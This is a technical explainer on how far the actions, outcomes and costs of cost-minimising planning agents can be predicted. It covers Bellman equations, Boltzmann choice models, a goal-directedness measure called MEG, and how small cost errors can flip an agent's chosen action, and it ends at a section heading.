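# How predictable are agents that plan by minimising a cost function?

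## What a cost-minimising planner does, and what there is to predict

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing what to do by predicting where possible actions would lead before taking any of them. A cost-minimising planner does this with a cost function, which gives each step a number, lower being better. The agent adds up the numbers along each course of action it considers and acts on the one with the lowest total. Finding a route on a map, delivering goods to a string of clients and solving a Rubik's Cube all fit this pattern. Planning is about as old as the field. One of the first AI programs, the General Problem Solver that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed in the late 1950s, was a planner.

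*Computational Models of Planning* (Geffner, 2013) describes three ways of getting an agent to act. A programmer can hardwire its responses (such as backing up when too close to a wall), the agent can learn them by trial and error or from examples, or it can plan, computing them from a model of the situation, the available actions and the goal. An observer here is anyone trying to predict the agent, with whatever knowledge and computing power they have. The observer can predict a hardwired robot by reading its rules, but to predict a planner they have to repeat its computation or find a way to work out the result without it.

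A cost-minimising planner is sometimes about as predictable as an agent can be, because anyone with the same information can work out the same plan. How often this is true depends on which of that information the observer has and what they want to predict.

### States, costs and plans

A delivery robot is at a depot with one parcel, and two roads lead to the customer. The northern road costs 2 to a junction and 4 from there to the door. The southern road costs 3 to a different junction and 4 from there to the door. These costs might represent minutes, battery charge, or a mixture of the two.

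A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, complete enough for the problem. Here it is the robot's position: depot, northern junction, southern junction or door. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, and a *transition* is the change of state that follows. A transition may be certain (driving north leads to the northern junction) or random. If it is random, the model includes P(s′ | s, a), the probability of ending up in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The *step cost* c(s, a) is the penalty for taking action a in state s. Work on reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, usually uses rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed.

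The *total cost* of a route is the sum of its step costs: 2 + 4 = 6 for the north and 3 + 4 = 7 for the south. For long or endless tasks, planners often *discount*: they multiply the cost of a step that is t moves ahead by γ^t, where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. Distant costs count for less, and γ = 1 gives the plain sum. With γ = 0.5, the totals are 4 for the north and 5 for the south. The northern total is still lower by 1, as it would be for any γ, because the routes differ only in their first step.

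A *plan* is a sequence of actions. In what Geffner calls classical planning, the planner knows the initial state and every action has one certain effect, so a plan is all the agent needs. An optimal plan reaches the goal at minimum total cost. When the effects of actions are uncertain, a plan can be out of date after a single step. The agent then needs a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every state it might reach, and the best policy has the lowest expected cost. An observer who has the policy could predict the agent's action in any state without knowing which states will occur.

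The standard way to write down what the planner is solving is the Bellman equation. In its cost form it reads:

V(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

V(s) is the lowest expected total cost from state s onward. Inside the brackets, c(s, a) is the cost of the next step, and the sum Σ adds up the lowest expected cost from each state that step might lead to, weighted by that state's probability. The discount γ shrinks that future part. "Min over a" means taking the smallest result across all available actions. For the robot, we calculate V backwards from the door, where V = 0. Each junction has V = 4. At the depot, V is the smaller of 2 + 4 and 3 + 4, which is 6, and the action that achieves it is "go north". The equation lets the planner compare single steps instead of whole routes, because V already includes the lowest expected cost of the rest of the journey.

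This relies on two textbook assumptions. The first is a *known environment*, meaning that the transition probabilities and costs in the planner's model match those of the world. The second is *additive cost*, meaning that the total cost is a sum, possibly discounted, of step costs that each depend only on the current state and action. Because costs are additive, a robot at the northern junction can ignore how it got there. The basic theory makes both assumptions, although many trained systems have to learn their model and some objectives can't be split into steps.

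### One decision, and then the next

At the depot, the robot predicts where each road leads, adds up the costs, compares 6 with 7, and drives north. It may then compute a new plan after each step or each surprise, which is called *replanning*. Geffner draws a related distinction between off-line search, in which the agent plans all the way to the goal before acting, and on-line search, in which it alternates between planning and acting.

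If both textbook assumptions hold and each action's effect is certain, replanning makes no difference, ties aside, because the rest of a cheapest route is itself a cheapest route from wherever the robot has reached. Replanning matters when something unforeseen happens. Suppose the robot reaches the northern junction and finds roadworks that raise the cost of the last leg from 4 to 12. Driving back to the depot costs 2 and the southern route from there costs 7. That total of 9 is less than 12, so the robot turns round. Adding the cost of 2 for reaching the junction, the delivery costs 11.

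An observer at the depot might reasonably have predicted that the robot would go north, carry straight on, deliver the parcel and incur a cost of 6. That observer would have been wrong about the *actions* at the second move, right about the *outcome*, since the parcel reached the customer, and off by 5 on the *cost achieved*. An observer can predict any one of these correctly and still get the others wrong. A pedestrian on the northern road cares which way the robot turns, the customer cares whether the parcel arrives, and the owner cares how much battery the robot uses.

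Even when nothing goes wrong, some aspects of an agent's behaviour can be predictable while others are not. In one of Geffner's examples, an agent has two tasks to do, each at a different location away from its own. Every action costs 1, so travelling to one task, doing it, travelling to the other and doing that costs 4 in either order. An observer can be certain of the total cost and that the agent will finish both tasks, without knowing which it will do first.

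### What it takes to name every move

Perfect action prediction is the most demanding of the three. To work out which routes are lowest-cost, an observer needs to know the cost function (here, driving time), the environment (the roads) and the starting state (the depot the robot leaves from). To know which route the robot will take, they also need to know its search procedure and its rule for breaking ties.

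The search procedure matters because real planners cannot check every possibility. Geffner calculates that a problem with 30 yes-or-no variables has just over a billion possible states, and one with 100 has more than 10^30, which would take around 4 × 10^15 years to list at ten million states a second. Planners therefore use *heuristics*, quick estimates of the remaining cost, to decide where to search. In route finding, the straight-line distance to the destination is a good heuristic. The search method A* adds this estimate to the cost so far and explores the states with the lowest total first. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost, A* still finds an optimal plan. But many of the heuristics that made planning practical on large problems can overestimate, so a planner that relies on them may return a plan that is not optimal.

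The lowest-cost plan and the lowest-cost plan an agent finds can be different, so an observer who computes the true optimum may predict the wrong plan. Suppose the second northern leg on the robot's map costs 6 instead of 4, so that the northern road costs 8 in all and the southern road still costs 7. Two robots with the same cost function, map and starting point can now choose different roads. A robot that searches to the end of each road goes south. A robot that looks only one step ahead compares the first legs, which cost 2 to the north and 3 to the south, and goes north.

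Knowing which program the agent runs is also not always enough to predict its plan. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, Ramírez and Geffner (2010) used a planner called LAMA in two modes. In one, it stopped at the first plan it found. In the other, it kept searching and reported the best plan it found within 240 seconds. An observer of an agent built on LAMA would want to know which mode it used, and perhaps how fast its machine was.

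Ties matter less, but an observer can't predict how the planner will break them from the costs alone. In the two-task example, the agent's first move might depend only on the order in which a programmer listed the locations. An observer who knows that order and the other four ingredients, and has the computing power to run the search, can reproduce the planner's choice exactly.

### When the observer has to settle for probabilities

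Few observers have all of that. A common fallback is the *Boltzmann model*, which assumes that an agent picks a plan of cost c with probability proportional to exp(−βc). Lower-cost plans are more likely, but none is certain. The number β (beta) sets how strongly the agent favours lower-cost plans. Ramírez and Geffner adopted the model because their earlier method assumed perfectly optimal agents, so it gave no useful result when an agent strayed slightly from the shortest path to its goal.

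For the robot, the probability of the northern route is

exp(−6β) / [ exp(−6β) + exp(−7β) ] = 1 / [ 1 + exp(−β) ].

This probability is 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.95 at β = 3. At β = 0 it is 0.5, so the robot chooses at random. As β grows without limit, the probability approaches 1, which *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) identifies with a perfectly rational chooser. The expected cost changes much less, from 6.27 at β = 1 to 6.05 at β = 3, so even an observer who is wrong about the road more than a quarter of the time can estimate the cost fairly well.

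A planner that reliably finds the minimum goes north every time, so the probability of 0.73 describes either noise in the agent or the observer's ignorance. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* gives a justification that suits the second reading. If an observer knows only how far, on average, an agent's choices fall short of the best, the distribution that adds no further assumptions is the one with maximum entropy, which is the Boltzmann distribution. A smaller average shortfall corresponds to a larger β.

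*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) points out that we can infer only the product of β and the scale of the rewards from an agent's choices. If the robot's costs are written in cents instead of euros, the same behaviour corresponds to a β one hundredth the size, so "β = 3" has no meaning unless the units are fixed. The paper also shows that, when there are at least three options, the formula's exponential form follows from a few conditions on rational choice, chiefly that the relative odds of two options should not depend on what else is available. With only two roads, other formulas would satisfy that condition equally well, so the 0.73 is a modelling choice.

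Near-duplicate plans cause a worse problem. Suppose the southern road has ten lanes and the observer counts each lane as a separate plan of cost 7. At β = 1 the probability of going north drops from 0.73 to 0.21, though nothing about the robot has changed. Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The formula gives the paraphrases a combined probability of about 91%. Ramírez and Geffner's method avoids this problem because it compares only the lowest-cost plan that fits an observation with the lowest-cost plan that does not. But it also ignores the number of plans when that number matters. If three of four equally low-cost and really different plans begin by going north, their method still rates north and south as equally likely.

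Later work has kept the formula but no longer treats β as a single fixed value. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) lets it vary from state to state, so an agent can choose well in some situations and carelessly in others. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), a study of how robots can learn from a few demonstrations, uses two values of β, one for the choice of overall strategy and one for how precisely the demonstrator carries it out. For the delivery robot, the first would apply to picking a road and the second to steering along it.

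The usual Boltzmann model leaves out the search procedure. It makes the probability of an action depend on how good the action really is, regardless of how hard it was to discover. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, tested how much this omission hurts prediction. They simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead in a maze with five exits of different value. A model that inferred each agent's search depth from its behaviour predicted 44% of next moves in unseen states, compared with 20% for the Boltzmann model and 16% for a model that assumed every agent looked 20 moves ahead. The agents were depth-limited searchers, so the model that inferred depth had the right form from the start. The exact figures are also less trustworthy than the ranking, because two of the models scored below the roughly 25% that a blind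 guess among four compass directions should get. The Boltzmann model also fitted nearly the same β to all five agents, so it could not distinguish the agent that looked one move ahead from the one that looked 20.

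## How planning relates to goal-directed behaviour

The delivery robot has a goal in the everyday sense, to get a parcel to a door, and it reaches that goal by planning. *Goal-directedness* means how strongly a system's behaviour aims at some result, and a system can have some of it without planning. A thermostat switches the heating on below 20°C and off above it, so an observer can predict that the room will settle near 20°C. The thermostat is slightly goal-directed, but it doesn't plan, because it doesn't predict what heating would do or compare it with an alternative.

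A planner can also lack a goal. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah describes an agent that searches through its possible actions and selects ones whose names begin with the letter A. It has a cost function (0 for "advance", 1 for "reverse") and minimises that cost, but it isn't trying to bring about any result in the world. If a programmer renamed "advance" to "go forward", the agent would stop advancing. One commenter objected that this is a trick of labelling, and that a definition could forbid the cost from depending on what actions are called. That would exclude this agent, so the example is weaker evidence than it first looks. Shah also claims that a system can be goal-directed without searching, and that claim doesn't depend on this example.

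Shah's own suggestion is that an agent is goal-directed if there is some goal that keeps predicting its behaviour well in new circumstances. Suppose one player of noughts and crosses uses minimax, a search that assumes the opponent will always make the best reply, and another looks up each position in a table of the moves minimax would choose. The two play identically. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the minimax player still plays perfectly, while the table player loses to almost anyone. Predicting that a player would try to win worked for both under the old rules, but it works only for the minimax player under the new ones.

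The thermostat also fails when its surroundings change. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) imagines connecting its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat increases its output, which makes the room colder still. A planner whose world model included the new wiring would switch the air conditioner off. So planning is one way, though perhaps not the only one, for a system to keep reaching the same result when its surroundings change.

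### When every behaviour minimises some cost

One definition calls a system goal-directed if it behaves as if it were minimising a cost. Part of its appeal comes from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about an agent choosing between gambles. Suppose the agent can compare any two gambles, its preferences never run in a circle, they don't flip abruptly when probabilities change slightly, and mixing two gambles with the same third one doesn't change which it prefers. Then the agent chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, which is a cost with its sign reversed. Levine adds a reason to expect such agents in practice, which is that competition may eliminate agents with circular preferences, because they will pay to trade their way around the circle and end up poorer.

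However, every behaviour passes this test. The research group AI Impacts, in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, credits Shah with the point that any history of behaviour fits some utility function, namely one that rates that history above all others. A cost function can likewise fit any behaviour by assigning, after each possible history, a cost of 0 to whatever the agent would do next and 1 to anything else. A robot that drives in circles around the depot until its battery dies minimises such a cost perfectly. This doesn't help an observer predict the robot, because they have to know what it does before they can write the cost down.

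Requiring the cost to be additive barely helps predict an agent's behaviour. For any policy, we can set c(s, a) to 0 if the policy takes action a in state s and to 1 otherwise, and the policy will have the lowest possible total cost. Setting every cost to zero also makes all behaviour optimal.

A more useful restriction is to let costs depend only on states, not on actions. Suppose the robot shuttles forever between the depot and the northern junction, although it could stay at either. If one place has a lower cost, going there and staying is better than shuttling. If the costs are equal, shuttling only ties with staying. No cost on positions alone makes shuttling strictly the best behaviour, so a claim that the robot is minimising such a cost can now be wrong. The restriction can also exclude too much, since a robot on patrol has a good reason to shuttle. To describe its goal, we would have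 to add something like "time since the last visit" to the state.

Another option is to require the cost function to be simple. "Deliver the parcel as fast as possible" is one line long and applies to any road map, whereas the rigged cost needs an entry for every situation. Ronny Fernandez takes a related view in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. He accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound, but thinks the important question is whether modelling a system as a maximiser is a *good idea*, rather than whether it is possible.

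*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, from AI Impacts, also disputes part of Shah's conclusion. It concedes that even a creature that only twitches maximises some utility function, but argues that agents still face pressure to become goal-directed. This is a claim about which agents are likely to exist, and it needs assumptions about competition or training that the theorem doesn't include.

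### Goals as a way of predicting

The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. We can predict a chess computer from its physics, from its design, or by assuming that it has the goal of winning and will do what serves that goal given its information. Dennett calls this last approach the *intentional stance*. People already attribute goals to AI. Levine notes that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

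In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify Dennett's idea with a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). It measures how much better than chance we can predict a system's decisions by assuming they serve a given utility function.

To do this, we need to know what behaviour a utility function predicts. MacDermott and colleagues don't want to assume that goal-directed agents are perfect, so they consider every level of success that an agent could have. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, following the same maximum-entropy reasoning that supports the Boltzmann model. When the agent can see the state and the state is all that matters for what happens next, these are Boltzmann policies, one for each value of β. The score is then:

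MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log p_β(a | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here p_β(a | s) is the probability that the Boltzmann policy gives to the action the agent took, n is the number of actions available, and Σ sums over the agent's decisions. E averages over the agent's real behaviour. The second term subtracts what an observer would achieve by guessing. When the agent makes several decisions in a row, p_β depends on each action's long-run value, which comes from a version of the Bellman equation in which the agent's later choices are also noisy.

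In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a small grid, sees that there is cheese to the left or the right, and moves one way or the other. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The Boltzmann policy therefore goes towards the cheese with probability

exp(β) / [ exp(β) + exp(−β) ] = 1 / [ 1 + exp(−2β) ].

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction is also 80%, which corresponds to β = ln 2, or about 0.69. Using base-2 logarithms, the score is

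0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 − log₂ 0.5 = −0.72 + 1 = 0.28 bits.

An observer who overrated the mouse and gave it a 90% chance of turning towards the cheese would score only 0.21 bits, because each wrong turn would lower the score sharply. The score is 1 bit for a mouse that always goes to the cheese, since β is infinite and the prediction is certain, and 0 for a mouse that moves at random.

A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.28 bits, with β = −ln 2, because the measure reflects how unlikely it is that the mouse's record with the cheese is an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could put a minus sign on such scores.

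Because MEG is maximised over β, it avoids the problem with units that Pitis raised. Doubling the utility halves the best β and does not change the score. But the score depends on the size of the task. Its maximum is the sum of log n over all decisions, so a mouse that makes ten two-way choices can score up to 10 bits.

If the observer doesn't know the utility function, they can search for the one that predicts best. But some utility function will fit any behaviour, so the emptiness objection applies again. MacDermott and colleagues address this by allowing only utility functions that depend on *target variables*, which the observer chooses and which can exclude the agent's own actions. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three utilities to try: preferring cheese, preferring no cheese, and being indifferent.

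The score does not depend on whether the system plans. For example, under the ordinary rules of noughts and crosses, the player that looks up its moves in a table gets the same score as the player that uses minimax.

### What the measure gives in a gridworld

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. On each move, wind has a 30% chance of pushing the agent one square further up than it intended. The goal is worth +10, cliff squares −10 and all other squares −1.

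They first made the agent worse by having it act at random some fraction of the time. The score for the true reward was 2.4 nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits) when that fraction was 10%, 0.20 at 50%, and almost zero at 80%. When they searched for the utility function that predicted best, the scores were higher, at 26.1, 2.9 and 0.10.

The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is large for an agent that nearly always makes the best move. A likely reason is that the agent errs as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. In the Boltzmann model, agents avoid serious mistakes more reliably than minor ones. Allowing for this agent's serious mistakes therefore requires a low β, and the model then predicts the good moves badly. So a low MEG score for the right goal can mean that the observer has the wrong model of how the agent errs.

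In the other experiment, the agent always acted optimally and the goal grew from one square to four.

| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A bigger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. That explains the fall in the middle column, but not the small rise at the end. The right-hand column stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility that rewards only those squares predicts this better than the true reward does. The search did worse than the true reward in the first row, presumably because it trains a neural network and can miss the best answer.

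This is a problem for an observer who wants to predict what the agent would do in a changed grid. If someone blocked the nearest goal squares, an agent that planned for the true reward would go to the others, but an observer relying on the utility that had best predicted its behaviour would have no reason to expect that. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour only in the situations the agent actually meets.

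*Discovering Agents* (Zachary Kenton and colleagues, 2023) gives an earlier definition, which counts a system as an agent if it adapts when someone alters how its environment works. The rewired thermostat fails this test. But the definition gives only a yes or a no, and MacDermott and colleagues show that the answer can depend on how the diagram is labelled. The mouse counts as an agent only if the diagram marks certain variables as "mechanisms".

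### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their arguments use variations of the mouse example.

If there is no cheese in the grid, wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other, so we can't distinguish a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that isn't. MEG gives both mice a score of 0 because neither can affect the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score available in that grid, so every behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. A defender of MEG can accept this, because MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as evidence about a goal and say explicitly that a lack of evidence doesn't show a lack of goal-directedness.

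In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think that the verdict here depends on how we formalise the mouse's influence on the outcome. But the verdict is the same under any such formalisation if the utility depends only on whether the mouse reaches the black hole. Both moves then have the same utility, so every value of β predicts a 50:50 split and the score is 0.

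Their question about how finely to describe a goal is harder. Is the mouse after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger? Would it still go if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow? These goals all lead to the same move in the original grid, so no measure based on that move can distinguish them. The defender's best answer is to run more tests, such as swapping the cheese for a different kind or delaying the meal. An observer doesn't need to settle the question to predict the mouse in the original grid, but would need to in order to predict it in a grocery store.

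MEG also doesn't reliably distinguish ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions affect a result only through some intermediate step, the agent's score for that step is at least as high as its score for the result. If a robot can please the customer only by getting the parcel to the door, its score for getting the parcel there will be at least as high as its score for pleasing the customer. This helps with short-term prediction, because an observer can find evidence of a goal without looking far ahead.

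Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that the measure becomes impossible to compute when agents respond to each other. They put two mice in the grid, each deciding where to go in light of the other's decision. The diagram of causes then contains a loop, which MEG's causal models don't allow. Game-theoretic methods can handle loops, but they take exponentially longer as the number of possible decisions grows. The algorithm for MEG partly avoids this problem because it doesn't need a diagram, only the ability to try out policies in the environment. If the second mouse has settled habits, we can treat it as part of the first one's environment, but this doesn't work if both mice keep adapting. MacDermott and colleagues themselves warn that the calculation may be intractable in large problems, even with a single agent.

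The most general objection, which MacDermott and colleagues accept, is that the score depends on what the observer chooses to measure. If we take a system's own actions as the target, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would be pointless. If we fail to measure what a system is actually pursuing, its score may be misleadingly low. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement describes the fit between a system and a modelling framework rather than a property of the system alone.

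That conclusion seems right, but it is a limited objection, because Dennett's account was always about whether a description helps someone make predictions. Once the observer has chosen the variables and the environment, the score for a given utility is fixed, and anyone else can check it. Rajcic and Søgaard say they are open to using such measures as practical tools, provided people state the assumptions. But they rule out reporting that a system "has" so many bits of goal-directedness without specifying the goal and the environment.

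### Looking for a goal inside the system

We often can't tell from behaviour alone whether a system has an unexpected goal or a mistaken belief. Levine's example is a drone that delivers a pizza to the middle of a highway because its map mislabels the highway as the destination. An observer might conclude that the drone's goal was to reach the highway.

One response is to judge whether a system is goal-directed by its internal workings. On this kind of account, a system is goal-directed if it represents some result, compares plans by how well they would achieve it, and acts on the best one. This is easy to check for an explicit planner like the delivery robot, because the cost function and the map are in the program. Nobody wrote them into a trained neural network, so researchers use *probes*, small models trained to extract information from the network's internal state. MacDermott and colleagues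 expect that understanding a network's internal algorithm could reveal which variables to measure, and could give answers that remain correct in new situations. In 2024, though, they still thought behaviour was the more practical place to start.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that a goal-directed system always represents its goal internally. Two systems can pursue cheese using completely different internal mechanisms, so a probe that works on one may fail on the other. A mouse might have learned to look for something yellow, in which case cheese is its goal partly because of its surroundings. They also cite El-Gaby and colleagues, who found brain activity in mice that tracks progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that a mouse can reach a goal without representing it.

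Researchers trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained probes to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about planners, because the networks only sorted data points into categories and had no outcome to bring about. The probes also used raw weights instead of the activity inside a running network.

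Probes on that activity have done better. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, decoded a rough map from a language model that was navigating a grid, and about 58% of the model's wrong moves were right according to that map. A purely behavioural score would count those moves against the model's goal-directedness, even though the fault may lie in its picture of the grid. However, editing the internal activity didn't reliably change the model's moves, so the model might not use the decoded map to choose them.

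## When the cost function fixes the action, and when a small change overturns it

Suppose an observer knows an agent's environment exactly, the agent's planner always finds the lowest-cost course of action, and the observer's copy of the cost function is wrong by at most a small amount e on any step. The observer's prediction of the cost the agent will achieve will then be only slightly wrong, but their prediction of its actions can be completely wrong.

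*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves both that a cost function can fix an agent's action and that a small change in the function can overturn it. The paper deals mainly with language models trained by reinforcement learning, and its theorems are about rewards, but reversing the sign of every reward turns them into theorems about costs.

Suppose the second leg of the delivery robot's northern road has a cost of 4.9, so the northern route totals 6.9 and the southern route still totals 7. The robot goes north. If the cost of that leg rises by 0.2, the northern route totals 7.1 and the robot goes south. An observer using the old figure would underestimate the lowest total by only 0.1, because it rose from 6.9 to 7, but would predict every move incorrectly.

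### Why the lowest total can't jump

Let Q(s, a) be the lowest expected total cost if the agent takes action a in state s and chooses optimally from then on. The Bellman equation for Q is

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

and the best action in a state is the one with the smallest Q.

There are now two versions of Q, one from the true costs and one from the observer's. Let D be the largest difference between them, over all states and actions. Part of any difference comes from the next step's cost, and that part is at most e. The rest comes from the future. If every option's total moves by at most D, the smallest total also moves by at most D, and averaging over possible next states can't enlarge the difference either. The discount then shrinks it to γD. So no difference exceeds e + γD, and since D is itself one of these differences,

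D ≤ e + γD, which gives D ≤ e / (1 − γ).

This is a contraction argument, because each pass through the equation shrinks differences in the future part by a factor of γ. Adding up an error of e on every step forever, discounted by γ per step, gives the same bound: e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and e = 0.1, the lowest total can be off by at most 1. With γ = 0.99 the limit rises to 10, because the agent gives more weight to later costs and the small errors in them add up. The total can therefore change smoothly and still change a lot. At γ = 1 the formula gives no limit, but if the task always ends within n steps, the error is at most n × e.

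### Why the best action can

When several numbers change slightly, the smallest value also changes only slightly, but a different one of them can become the smallest. Xu considers an exact tie, where actions a₁ and a₂ both have the lowest Q in some state, and shows that an arbitrarily small change in the step costs can break the tie in favour of either action.

The obvious proof would be to lower one step cost slightly and follow the consequences, but one step can contribute to the totals of many states, including those after a₁. Xu works backwards instead. Lower Q for a₂ in that state by a tiny amount δ, leave the other tied actions alone, and rearrange the Bellman equation to find the step costs that would produce the altered Q:

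c(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The first term changes by at most δ and the second by at most γδ, so each step cost changes by at most (1 + γ)δ. Under these costs a₂ is the only best action. Since δ can be as small as we like, no nonzero error in an observer's estimate of a tied agent's costs is small enough to rule out a wrong prediction.

Breaking ties at random doesn't help. If an agent chooses evenly among m tied actions, the same tiny change raises the probability of one of them from 1/m to 1. The change moves half of the probability when two roads are tied, and 90% when ten are.

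However, Xu also shows that a tiny change in the cost function can remove actions from the set of best ones but can't add an action that was clearly worse. If the best action is unique, and remains unique under all sufficiently similar cost functions, the policy changes continuously with the cost function. When the list of actions is finite, the agent can't shift gradually from one action to another, so a small enough change leaves its choice in a given state the same.

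Designers can use this sensitivity. Xu discusses a training method by Aggarwal and Welleck that gives a language model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 0.0003 for every token (roughly, a word or part of a word) by which its reasoning misses a requested length. Missing by 100 tokens lowers the reward by only 0.03, but if long and short reasoning both reach the right answer, this small penalty determines which earns more. The trained models learned to keep to the requested length.

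### How large a gap is large enough

In most decisions, one action has a lower total cost than any other. The *cost gap* in a state is the difference in total cost between the best action and the second best. Pokou (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, proves that the best action stays the same wherever this gap is more than twice the largest error in Q. The factor is two because the observer may underestimate the best action's cost and also overestimate another action's. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) uses the same threshold for errors in a neural network's scores.

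Combining this with Xu's bound on Q gives a condition in terms of the step costs:

cost gap > 2e / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and e = 0.1, the gap must exceed 2. An observer who finds a gap this large using their own slightly wrong costs can predict the agent's action with certainty, because the argument holds whether the gap is computed from the agent's costs or the observer's.

No smaller threshold would work for every environment. Suppose two roads lead into separate endless circuits. If every step on the better circuit costs e more than the observer thinks, and every step on the other costs e less, a gap of exactly 2e/(1 − γ) becomes a tie. Many real choices are safe with a smaller gap. Two routes that soon rejoin share all their later costs, so errors in those costs cancel. An error that raises every road's total by the same amount doesn't change the choice either. In the original delivery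 problem, where the totals were 6 and 7 without discounting, each road has two legs, so the robot's choice is certain as long as the observer is off by less than 0.25 on each leg. At 0.25, the worst case is 2.25 + 4.25 for the north and 2.75 + 3.75 for the south, a tie at 6.5.

When the gap is too small, the observer can still rule out every action whose total is more than 2e/(1 − γ) above the best, which may leave two candidates out of a hundred.

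But e has to cover the worst error anywhere, and an observer who estimated the costs from data usually knows only the average error. A planner may head for exactly the states where the estimate is bad. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas summarises a mathematical analysis of a related problem, training an agent on an estimated reward. For many estimation methods, large classes of realistic data give no worst-case guarantee of how well the agent will perform.

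*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) points out that confusing two actions is more likely when the gap between them is small, but that the resulting loss is then small too. Xu's bound limits this loss. The agent's policy is optimal for the true costs, and switching between the true costs and the observer's changes any policy's total by at most e/(1 − γ). Measured by the observer's costs, the agent will therefore do at most 2e/(1 − γ) worse than the best possible. The robot's owner can ignore near-ties, but the pedestrian on the northern road can't, because the cost function leaves out how the choice of road affects them.

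Xu makes a similar point about language models. Two answers with nearly equal reward can differ in ways that matter a great deal, because the user reads the words themselves, whereas moves in Go or chess are only a way to win.

### Where the near-ties are

Pokou pictures the set of states as a map divided into regions, one for each best action. If Q varies continuously from state to state, the gap falls to zero on the borders. A small error in the costs can change the action only in states with small gaps, which typically lie near a border. Whether an observer should worry depends on how much time the agent spends in those states.

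Some agents seem to spend a lot of time in states where the gap in Q between the top actions is small. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) notes that these gaps are often quite small in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network estimates Q, and reports an average of 0.04 in one case. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that while such agents were learning Atari games, the top-rated action changed in a large fraction of states within a handful of updates. They think the most likely cause is the noisy updates of deep learning, so small gaps are at most part of the explanation. Even so, inspecting one of these agents just before an update would have been a poor guide to its choices shortly afterwards.

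The problem may be even worse for language models, because many sentences can be equally good continuations. Xu adds that a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise creates a huge number of ties, since every line of reasoning that reaches the answer earns the same reward. The uncertain states then extend beyond a thin strip along a border.

Costs can also drift while the agent works. Zhang, Imani and Lan (2026), in *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates*, show that the optimal policy stays fixed while rewards and transition probabilities gradually change, provided the gap stays above zero in every state that matters. The policy can switch when a gap reaches zero, and an agent near a tie may switch back and forth, which they call chattering. If traffic moves the northern total between 6.9 and 7.1 from one morning to the next, a robot that replans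 daily will keep changing roads, even though its lowest total stays between 6.9 and 7.0.

All of this assumes a finite list of actions. A steering angle can take any value in a range, and an angle very close to the best has almost the same total cost. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) notes that the gap typically vanishes in such problems even when there is only one best action. How closely an observer can predict the action then depends on how quickly the total rises as the agent moves away from the best action. Suppose that steering d degrees off the best angle adds at least 0.05 × d² to the total, and that the observer's totals are wrong by at most 0.1. The angle the agent picks can then be at most 0.2 worse than the best by the observer's figures, so 0.05 × d² ≤ 0.2 and d is at most 2 degrees. This is probably accurate enough to predict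 where the robot will be in a second's time. If the total rises very slowly, the same error allows a much wider range of angles.

### Removing the jump by adding randomness

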